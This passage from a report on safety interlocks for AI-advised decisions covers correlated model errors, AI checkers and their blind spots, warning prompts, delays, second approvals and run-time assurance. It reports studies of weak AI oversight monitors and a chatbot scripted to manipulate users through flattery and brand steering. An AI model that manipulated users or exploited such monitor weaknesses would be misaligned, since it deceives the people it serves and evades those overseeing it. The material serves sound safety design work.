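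### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Comparing two sensors helps only if they fail separately. Ice could freeze both, or a workshop could miscalibrate both in the same direction, and the difference between them might stay below 5.5 degrees. Engineers who design safety equipment for chemical plants and other machinery can estimate this risk using IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard uses a beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures that also disable its duplicate.

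Suppose that each of two identical components fails with probability *p* when needed. The probability that both fail is roughly

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers separate failures that coincide. If *p* is 1% and the components are independent, both fail about once in 10,000 uses. With a β of 10%, both fail about once in 930 uses, and almost all of those failures are shared. Reducing β to 1% would make a double failure more than five times rarer, without making either component more reliable.

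The standard estimates β with a checklist that gives credit for measures such as separating the cables, using different designs and testing for heat and vibration. For sensors, β is usually between 1% and 10%. These figures cover random hardware faults but not design mistakes, which affect every copy of a program at once.

Wrong advice is often closer to a design mistake. If a security tool and its interlock both read the same vendor's list of malicious addresses, every false entry will cause the same error in both, so β for that kind of error is 100%. At Minab, an interlock that checked targets against the Defense Intelligence Agency's database would have had the same problem.

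### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Studies consistently find that AI models from different companies share more errors than chance would produce. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated this experiment with 48 versions written by various AI models in three programming languages. At least two versions failed on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, where changing the model or the language offers little protection.

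Versions whose failures were correlated were still useful. When Ron and colleagues grouped them in threes and took a majority vote, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. About two thirds of the possible groups of three did not fail at all.

Multiple-choice tests show the same tendency. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. If better models replace both the adviser and the checker,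 the two may therefore share a larger proportion of their remaining errors.

Models can share more errors than random choice would predict simply because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by using other models' mistakes on each question as the baseline. Across 38 models, pairs still shared more errors than expected, but the excess was about half as large among the pairs whose writing differed most as among those whose writing was most alike. They measured similarity by compressing the models' texts together, which reveals shared patterns. Comparing the texts by meaning did not distinguish pairs with a larger excess from those with a smaller one.

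These results make majority voting a doubtful safeguard. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For the missile program, Ron and colleagues compared their trios with the average version rather than the best one, so their result conflicts with this one less than it seems to.

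An interlock could instead fire whenever any model disagrees with the majority. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, so this trigger would have missed a wrong majority answer on at most 1.6% of them. But it would also have fired every time a weak model got an easy question wrong, and those false interventions might have made it unusable.

A person may be a more independent checker than another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. A human checker would be less independent if they read the same AI-written summary as the operator.

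### Using one model to check another

Checking an answer is a different task from producing one, so knowing that two models make the same mistakes is not enough to tell how well one can check the other's work. Song tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), using 30 pieces of code and text written by one model, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a leading model from another company raised this to 56.7%.

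The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the improvement may have come from the outside model's ability rather than its independence. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors, which is far too many for an interlock that has to stop an irreversible action by itself.

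Checkers also tend to favour models that resemble them. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be right and 67% of a Llama model's, but the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against 41%.

The most useful figure for an interlock is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured this in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, using mathematics problems with known solutions. The same inexpensive checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a very small model and 55% of those from a much larger one, which made fewer but subtler mistakes. A team that upgrades its adviser but keeps the old checker may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors.

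On harder problems, a stronger checker reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to about 5%. But it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it also rejected roughly 15% of the right ones. An analyst whose interlock stopped 15% of correct actions would probably soon look for a way round it.

Rajput and colleagues also found that a checker's own records can fail to show the errors it misses. In one experiment, they repeatedly retrained the answering model on corrections to the answers that the checker had rejected, which made the model worse. The checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%, because the checker could not count the errors it had missed.

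Designers should test a checker on past cases where the truth is known from other evidence, such as a forensic examination of the server or an inspection of the site. The share of wrong recommendations it accepts is its rate of missed interventions, and the share of right ones it rejects is its rate of false interventions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that write and test software, calls for remeasuring the independence of models after every update.

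Giving the checker different evidence may help more than choosing a different brand of model. For example, a second chatbot given only the finished report on the Chinese ship would have had little evidence that the report was wrong.

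## Prompts: warnings, confirmations and questions

A prompt prevents an error only if the operator pays attention to it and then finds a reason to reject the advice. A prompt still lets the operator follow the advice, so it does little harm when the advice is right, and designers are tempted to add prompts everywhere.

### The main designs

Suppose a security tool wrongly labels a payroll server as infected and an analyst is about to disconnect it. An interlock could prompt the analyst in any of these ways:

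- A plain warning. The analyst sees a note that the firewall recorded no suspicious traffic from the server, and can ignore it.
- A confirmation box. The analyst has to click "Disconnect" a second time, or type the server's name.
- A request to commit first. The analyst examines the logs and records a judgement, infected or clean, before the tool displays its own.
- A request for a reason. The analyst has to name one way the verdict could be wrong, such as a backup job that looks like ransomware because it rewrites thousands of files.
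- A partial explanation. The tool displays some of its evidence, such as a list of the changed files, and the analyst has to work out whether it adds up to an infection.

Asking operators to commit to their own judgement first works only if the tool withholds its advice until they have done so. The interlock therefore has to select the cases for this prompt before the operator sees any advice. The other designs can select cases later, when the operator is about to act.

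### Cognitive forcing

The more demanding designs are cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision and make the person analyse the case. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to work through a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out a second diagnosis before settling on the first.

It draws on dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions with fast rules of thumb (System 1) and only a few with slow, effortful analysis (System 2). Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people rarely weigh each recommendation and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general view of its competence. Adding an explanation may not help, because people can take its mere presence as a sign of competence.

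If this is right, forcing people to think should lead them to follow fewer wrong recommendations. Stricter designs should work better but be less popular. A plain warning should achieve little, since people can dismiss it without thinking. No design should help much when careful thought would not expose the error.

### The first experiment on AI advice

Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea on 199 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI suggested answers, but in a quarter of the questions it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

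Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs. In the first, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the second, they answered alone and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. The table gives the share of questions on which participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

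| | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with forcing. Papers in this field call following wrong advice "overreliance", although it is a form of compliance. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. On a stricter measure, which also required participants to choose the best replacement, accuracy rose from 3% to 9%, but participants did not follow the wrong advice significantly less often.

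Forcing barely changed overall accuracy. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt slightly when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages puts accuracy on those questions at about 67% with forcing and 72% without. That loss would be worth accepting before an irreversible strike, but not before a routine change of camera angle.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people commit to an answer first over simply making them wait.

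The study offers only limited evidence for its most repeated finding, that people disliked the designs that worked best. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. Their trust in the AI and their wish to use it again were only slightly lower, and neither difference was significant. The claim rests mainly on a correlation: participants who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. This could just mean that trusting people follow an AI more readily, whatever the design.

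Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped most among people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. This result also depends on the measure. People with a high need for cognition improved from 8% to 29% at picking the right ingredient, and those with a low need improved from 9% to 26%, nearly the same gain. The gap was clear only on the stricter measure.

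### Explanations and the effort of checking

If people do better because they are made to think, a partial explanation should help them more than a full one. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested this in two studies in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

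People followed fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and fewest with a full one. This result does not fit the theory well and seems to conflict with the meal experiment, where people given an explanation found the right ingredient only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong.

The difference may be how much work it takes to check the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked online workers to find the exit from a maze with an AI's help. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance. Other versions drew the route on the maze, and the simplest changed the route's colour from red to blue where it hit a wall, so a wrong answer was obvious at a glance. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), explanations helped across five such studies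 with 731 people only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In the meal experiment, the explanations mostly gave figures for the suggested replacements, but the mistake was in an ingredient that the AI had overlooked.

An interlock should show the evidence in a form the operator can check in seconds. A drone pilot could see the recommended descent drawn over the terrain, with the stretch below the hilltop in red. An analyst could see the firewall record beside the address the server supposedly contacted.

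De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, reports that participants engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt able to reason through the problem, and otherwise relied on the AI. Operators may therefore take prompts least seriously in the hardest cases.

### Asking what could be wrong

AI systems now often ask users to approve a multi-step plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about such plans on 214 people, who reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up council meeting minutes. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step.

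After a first look, one group had to choose a step and identify an assumption behind it. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans. It accepted significantly fewer than the group that considered "what if", but not significantly fewer than the control group. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, its odds of judging a plan correctly were less than half those of the control group. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the question about assumptions, but their results do not establish that it is better than asking no question. Asking both questions did not help either.

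Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, although it was associated with the most overreliance. A team choosing a prompt should therefore compare the errors operators make with each version, as well as ask which one they prefer.

### A plain warning at the right moment

In one recent experiment, a plain warning did better than a more demanding prompt, although cognitive forcing theory gives little reason to expect much from a plain warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that was scripted to steer them at certain points, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate AI model monitored the conversation, and in two of the groups an animated dog warned participants when the model detected manipulation.

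Without any intervention, participants complied with 71.7% of the recommendations meant to steer them. A warning alone cut this to 53.7%. Participants who also had to write a reply to the warning complied with 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either other group. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could not show whether writing a reply weakened the warning, but there was no sign that it helped. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance.

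The warning changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message. Tests of a prompt should therefore count the wrong actions operators take, because counting the errors they report could miss the benefit.

In Skitka's flying task, showing the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no effect. The dog appeared only when the monitoring model detected something suspicious, and the model's output matched the script about 80% of the time. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but they fit the idea that a prompt works when its appearance gives the operator new information.

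General warnings given in advance may still help. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute found that people who had classified tissue images with a biased AI's help kept making its mistakes after the help stopped. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) found that telling people the AI could be wrong reduced this carry-over. The carry-over is a problem for any interlock that asks operators to commit to a judgement before seeing the tool's advice. An analyst who has worked with a faulty tool for a year may reach its wrong verdict on their own, and the tool will then seem to confirm their judgement.

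### When thinking harder does not help

Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs on 373 people making decisions about mental health emergencies with advice from a biased AI. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the designs reduced the influence of the bias on judgements about the risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

An earlier experiment on similar decisions, reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, suggests a possible reason. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis, so the same call could describe a white man to one participant and a Black man to another. Racial or religious bias in the recommendations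 shows up only when someone compares many cases, so a participant could think hard about one call and still find nothing wrong with the recommendation.

In that experiment, a biased AI's recommendations swayed both the 438 clinicians and the 516 non-experts, but the AI swayed neither group when it only flagged a feature of the call and left the choice of action to them. A security tool could report that a server is sending encrypted data to an unfamiliar address, without recommending that the analyst disconnect it. This changes the cue itself, so it needs no interlock. It would not have helped with the Chinese ship, where the description of the cargo was itself wrong.

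### Habituation

People respond less to a signal the more often they encounter it, which psychologists call habituation. For example, a browser may warn that it cannot confirm a website's identity when the owner has only forgotten to renew a certificate. After enough harmless warnings, users click through without reading, even on the rare occasion when someone is impersonating their bank.

Vance and colleagues (2018) studied habituation to security warnings with brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, this work indicates that changing a warning's appearance can slow habituation. A designer might vary the warning's colour, layout or position.

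Changing a warning's appearance helps operators notice it but gives them no more reason to believe it. If 99 of every 100 warnings are false, even an operator who reads each one carefully will learn that it is nearly always safe to continue. The alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike may have had this problem, in which case brighter colours would have changed little. A trigger that produces fewer false warnings is the more lasting remedy.

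Poonsiriwong and colleagues report two other findings from security research that bear on the design. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) drew attention to important information by temporarily blocking the risky option, which made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. Jenkins and colleagues (2016) found that people disregarded a warning much less often if it appeared when they were not in the middle of another task. An interlock could therefore hold a minor prompt until a drone pilot has finished a turn. It cannot delay an urgent prompt, so some of the most important prompts will appear while the pilot is in the middle of a task and more likely to disregard them.

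Confirmation boxes cause a similar problem called approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after approving many requests that are nearly all harmless. People who supervise AI coding agents face it when the agent asks permission for each command. People probably stop paying attention to repeated questions too. De Jong warns that users may learn to answer a repeated prompt without thinking, and an analyst who has to give a reason for doubt 40 times a day will soon start pasting in a stock sentence.

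### From online volunteers to trained operators

Most of these results come from people doing unfamiliar tasks online with little at stake. In *AI Watchdog*, participants chose a hotel but did not have to stay in it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment inspired by a risk-assessment system in Spanish prisons, but its 150 participants were laypeople, partly because they were easier to recruit than officials.

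Professional training does not stop people from following wrong advice. Biased recommendations swayed the clinicians in the hotline experiment, and false fire warnings misled airline pilots. Professionals may be more patient with prompts, though. The researcher Riva, quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM, suggests that people in fields such as healthcare and law may be more willing to accept extra effort, while users of consumer products tend to abandon a system that demands it.

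De Jong is less optimistic, because many workplaces judge people by how much they get done. A 30-second pause on each of 200 alerts would take 100 minutes out of an analyst's shift. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six ways of making a chatbot harder to use on 24 people, and all six increased their workload and the time they took. One required users to draft their own answer first, and another made them hold down four keys at the corners of the keyboard to read the reply. The extra effort helped when it went into the task but got in the way when it went into managing the interface. A pilot with both hands on the controls could not take on that extra interface work.

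The biggest difference between these experiments and operational work is probably how often the tool is wrong. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the meal questions, and three of the five writing plans were faulty, so participants were regularly reminded that checking was useful. An operator whose tool is wrong once in 200 cases gets almost no such reminders. The experiments were also short, about 15 minutes for the meal questions and about an hour for the writing plans, so neither could show whether a prompt still works after six months of night shifts.

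The effects may well differ in size in remote piloting and cyber defence. But operators there probably also often follow wrong advice they could have caught, and a well-timed prompt probably prevents some of these errors but leaves many in place. Even in favourable conditions, participants followed about half of the wrong suggestions.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

A prompt pays for itself if the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes and the good actions it discourages. In symbols, it is worth having when

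*psH* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*dL*

Here *p* is the share of prompted actions that are wrong, *s* is the share of wrong actions that the prompt stops, and *H* is the harm each stopped action would have done. *c* is the burden of answering the prompt, *d* is the share of right actions that the prompt makes the operator abandon, and *L* is the loss from each abandoned action.

Suppose software recommends moving a drone's search to a new area. A wrong move wastes 60 minutes, and so does staying put when the recommendation was right. Answering the prompt takes one minute. Assume the prompt works about as well as forcing did in the meal experiment, stopping 16% of the wrong moves and 5% of the right ones.

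If the prompt appears with every recommendation and 5% of them are wrong, it saves an average of about half a minute each time but loses nearly four. If it appears only when a second source disagrees, and half of those recommendations are wrong, it saves an average of 4.8 minutes and loses 2.5. The prompt breaks even when about one recommendation in three is wrong. That threshold would be far lower if taking the action wrongly did much more harm than holding back.

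Some practical rules follow from this and from the experiments:

- Use a prompt only if the operator can find evidence against the advice in the time available. If there is no such evidence, or no time to look at it, choose a different response.
- Trigger it on a specific sign of error, such as a disagreement between sensors, and put that sign in the prompt.
- Start with a plain warning. Add a question or a required reply only if a trial with the actual operators shows that it prevents more errors.
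- Record how often operators change course after a prompt, and how often they were right to. If they almost never do, improve the trigger or remove the prompt.
- Do not make a prompt the only protection against an irreversible action. If operators go ahead with half of the wrong strikes they are warned about, half of those strikes still happen.

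## Delays, second approvals and staged execution

A delay, unlike a prompt, stops the operator from acting at once. It can give the operator time to think, let new evidence arrive or give someone else a chance to object. Each purpose needs a different length of delay and a different task.

| Purpose of the wait | What happens during it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | The operator compares the advice with a particular piece of evidence | As long as the comparison takes, often 10 to 60 seconds |
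| New evidence | A sensor takes another reading or a colleague fetches a record, while the operator does other work | Until the evidence arrives |
| An objection | Another person examines the case and can stop the action | Long enough for that person to notice the request and check it, usually minutes or hours |

If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, new evidence would probably have helped them, since the computer was likely to reclassify the aircraft even if they did nothing.

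The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. An objection window lets the action go ahead when time runs out, so a wrong strike goes through if the reviewer is asleep. Requiring a second approval prevents this, but it also blocks a justified strike until someone agrees. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a set time for each review and passing the review to someone else if the usual reviewer is unavailable.

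### Experiments on time to think

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained 47 online workers to predict whether a student would pass a class, using facts such as past failures and absences. The workers then judged 36 more students, this time with an AI's prediction shown for each. In eight cases the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on sooner.

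Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. When the predictions about students were not reversed, participants disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had, so extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree. The trend was only just statistically significant. The experiment changed the deadline along with the minimum wait, so it is better evidence against rushing people than for making them wait.

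In a second experiment, with 479 people, one group had 25 seconds to judge a student when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, this group judged 37.5% of students correctly, compared with 36.4% for people who always had 17.5 seconds. Another group, which had the same variable times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high, judged 43.8% correctly. The design could not separate the effect of the extra time from that of the confidence label. People who had no AI judged 61.8% of the same students correctly, so the extra time undid only a small part of the harm from the wrong advice.

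A more recent experiment is closer to a real interlock because it delayed only some decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, had people answer 30 science questions, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of ten. In one group, anyone whose trust was above eight had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice before making a final choice. When trust was that high, the pause made people switch to a wrong answer less often and improved their accuracy.

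Each group had only about 30 people, none of them professional operators. Drone pilots also cannot give a trust rating after every cue, and when Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from earlier answers, their methods were poor at detecting high trust. A disagreement between sensors would be a more practical trigger for the pause.

Other researchers have slowed the advice itself. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, argued that a quick response suits a word processor but may not suit a decision about parole. One of the forcing designs in the meal experiment also made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. Such a wait can help only if the operator uses it to work on the problem. Srinivasan and Thomason showed people with low trust the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds, but the delay did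 not make them better at using the advice, possibly because they had already given their own answer and had nothing left to do.

### How a delay can make experts reject good advice

People also judge advice by how long it takes to arrive. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) found that people trusted an algorithm's prediction less when it arrived slowly. They seem to expect prediction to be easy for a machine, so they don't take slowness as a sign of care.

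With chatbots, a moderate wait can have the opposite effect. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants rated answers from the same model higher after about nine seconds than after two or 20. Some took the pause as a sign of deliberation, while one person who waited 20 seconds wondered whether the internet had cut off. In both studies, the wait changed people's opinion of the answers, although they couldn't tell from it whether a particular answer was right.

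In a study by Rastogi and colleagues, participants agreed with an AI's high-confidence predictions 88% of the time when their time limit was constant, but 84% of the time when it varied without explanation. The researchers suggest that giving extra time only to doubtful cases made the AI seem worse than it was. An interlock should therefore show the operator that it is holding the action, and why, so that the operator does not blame the automated adviser.

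Experts may be especially likely to react this way. In *ContextBuddy*, a paper on a tool for security analysts, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) warn, citing earlier research, that delaying recommendations can lead experienced analysts to disregard good ones. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, doctors whose trust was low rejected 68% of correct AI diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 40% otherwise.

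A study of ear disease is consistent with the warning. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's answer. When the two differed, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis 66% of the time and senior residents 84%. When professors rejected it, they were right in only 11 of 26 cases. But no group saw the AI's answer immediately, so the study can't show whether the delay made professors more likely to reject it.

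### Why two people may be only one check

Two reviewers who read the same screen are not fully independent checks, because they can both miss an error that the screen does not show. Suppose that 70% of wrong recommendations leave some sign on the analyst's display, and that each reviewer independently notices 60% of the visible signs. One reviewer then catches 42% of the wrong recommendations, and two catch 59%. Adding more reviewers cannot raise the share above 70%.

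Now suppose the second reviewer has a different source, which also reveals 70% of the errors, independently of the first source. The two reviewers together catch 66%, and the most that any number of people could catch from the two sources rises to 91%.

Even the 59% figure depends on each reviewer looking as carefully as someone working alone. People often put less effort into a task when others share responsibility for it, which psychologists call social loafing. The first reviewer may expect the second to catch any mistake, and the second may assume the first has already looked. Adding a second person did not help in Skitka's flying task, but those pairs shared a display and a task, so little can be inferred from the result about a reviewer with separate evidence.

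Several changes make the second check more independent:

- Hide the machine's recommendation and the first person's decision until the second person has recorded a judgement.
- Give the second person another source. If the first analyst has read the security tool's report, the second should look at the firewall log or call the server's owner.
- Ask an open question. "What is this building used for now?" requires more investigation than "Do you approve this target?"
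- Let the second person refuse without having to persuade the first, who may be more senior.

A drone pilot and a camera operator who watch the same video are not independent, even if they sit in different rooms. A second approver with a recent satellite image, or a radio link to people near the target, would provide a more independent check.

### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for a meeting of the company's engineers, which described a "trend of incidents" involving, among other factors, changes made with generative AI. According to the newspaper's article, which SoylentNews reposted, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell said that junior and mid-level engineers would now need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

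Amazon denies that these engineers need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) in Fortune. The Pragmatic Engineer quotes a version of the newspaper's text without the words "will now", so it could describe an existing practice, but Amazon's denial covers that too. The company did apparently slow some changes down. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" with temporary measures to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business.

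According to Amazon, only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer made a commission error by following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer asked to approve the change might have done so after reading it and the same wiki page, but would have had a better chance of noticing the problem by checking how the system currently worked. The case cannot show whether second approval works, because there are no public figures on outages before and after any sign-off rule.

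Reviewing every change also takes a lot of time. If eight junior engineers each make five AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper review takes ten minutes, their senior colleague must spend six hours and 40 minutes a day on reviews. This is likely to cause approval fatigue. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has said that people who repeatedly approve the actions of AI agents do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells such agents and gains if customers drop human review. Brandwine's remark is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with AWS's advice to keep approvals for high-risk actions.

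### Staged execution

Amazon blamed the AI-related incident partly on its own systems, which let one engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. Staged execution limits such spread because the operator first acts on a small part of the system, measures the result, and then continues or reverses the action. The first stage produces evidence that was not available beforehand, such as what an analyst finds on a computer that the tool flagged as infected.

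Staged execution requires an action that can be divided into steps and easily reversed, and any harm has to show up before the next stage. Resetting passwords or installing software can meet these conditions. A drone can descend 20 metres and compare its altitude readings before going further, but it cannot fire a missile in stages.

Suppose a security tool marks 500 office computers as infected with password-stealing software, and nothing suggests that the infection is spreading quickly. Five analysts are available, and each needs ten minutes to examine a computer. They might isolate the computers from the network as follows.

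| Time | Action | Check before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Isolate 5 computers chosen at random | Examine all 5. Continue if at least 4 are infected. |
| 9:10 | Isolate 20 more at random | Examine 10 of them. Continue if at least 8 are infected. |
| 9:30 | Isolate 75 more | Watch for failed services and calls to the help desk for 15 minutes. Continue if no essential service has failed. |
| 9:45 | Isolate the other 400 | Keep watching, and reconnect any computer that proves healthy. |

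If a bad detection rule has marked 500 healthy computers, the team finds out after disconnecting five of them for ten minutes. If half of the 500 are healthy, the plan has about a 19% chance of passing the first check and about a 1% chance of passing both of the first two. If the tool marked 95% of the computers correctly, the plan has about a 97% chance of passing both. The check at 9:30 tests instead for broken services that many people need, since even a correct isolation can break one.

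The team should leave out any computer, such as one that controls hospital equipment, that could endanger someone if disconnected, and approve its disconnection separately. They should also reconnect one of the first five before 9:45, to test the channel that isolation software normally keeps open for the reconnect command.

This caution leaves the last 400 computers on the network for 45 minutes. The team can reduce the risk by blocking the attacker's known addresses at the firewall at 9:00, and can undo the block in seconds.

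A small rollout stage can miss a fault that only appears under certain conditions. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a Microsoft software fix with a bug that locked up servers under a particular kind of load. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months before it contributed to an outage in November 2026. Waiting longer between stages would not have exposed the bug unless that load occurred. Stages work better against faults that appear immediately, like the one in the CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of computers in 2024.

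### When waiting is the danger

A longer delay catches more errors at first, but the benefit levels off once the operator has read the evidence or the reviewer has replied. The harm from delaying a correct action may keep growing, as when ransomware spreads, or come all at once, as when a missile hits. The delay should end when waiting longer is expected to do more harm than it prevents.

Suppose that ransomware has infected five of the 500 computers and the number doubles every five minutes. It will reach all 500 in about 33 minutes, before the last stage of the timetable. The team should isolate everything immediately and then reconnect in stages, starting with a few computers that analysts have found clean. Isolation after a false alarm would lose 500 people part of a morning's work, whereas waiting during a real attack could lose the company every file on those computers. Isolating first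 works because the team can reverse it later but may not be able to reverse the encryption.

Remote pilots may not have time for stages in either order. Two aircraft that are two kilometres apart and flying towards each other, each at 100 metres per second, will collide in ten seconds. The pause that Srinivasan and Thomason tested would use all of that time. If video and commands together take two seconds to travel between the aircraft and a remote pilot, only eight seconds are left for the pilot to understand the situation and for the aircraft to turn, so a second approver would barely have time to read the request.

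## Blocks and automatic takeover

An interlock that blocks an action only has to detect that the action is unacceptable, while one that takes over also needs a safe alternative and a way to carry it out.

A block works only where doing nothing is safe. If software blocks a command to erase a server, the server stays as it was. But an aircraft keeps moving after a command is blocked, and its current course may lead into a hillside. Blocks therefore suit weapons and networks better than steering, where automatic takeover is often the only response that helps.

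A false block also leaves the operator free to try something else or ask for help, whereas a false takeover causes harm directly, as MCAS did when it pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737s that were in no danger of stalling.

Automatic takeover is also useful on networks. An engineer who changes a router's settings remotely can set it to restore the old ones after ten minutes unless the engineer confirms the change. If the engineer follows bad advice and cuts off their own connection, they can't confirm the change, so the router restores the old settings.

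### Run-time assurance

Engineers usually build takeovers by a method called run-time assurance. A safety mechanism sits between the controller and the machine, lets acceptable commands through and replaces dangerous ones. The controller can be a person, ordinary software or a neural network, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain. On a drone flying towards a building, the mechanism would have four parts:

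1. A monitor tracks the drone's position and speed.
2. A recovery function, simple enough to test thoroughly, brakes hard and then hovers.
3. A switching rule determines when the recovery function replaces the pilot's commands.
4. A return rule determines when the pilot gets control back.

#### Finding the last safe moment

The monitor cannot simply watch for contact with the building. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit it yet, Hobbs and colleagues point out, but nothing can now stop it from doing so. The monitor has to keep the vehicle in states from which the recovery still works. For a vehicle braking in a straight line, that means

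*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*) + *vt*

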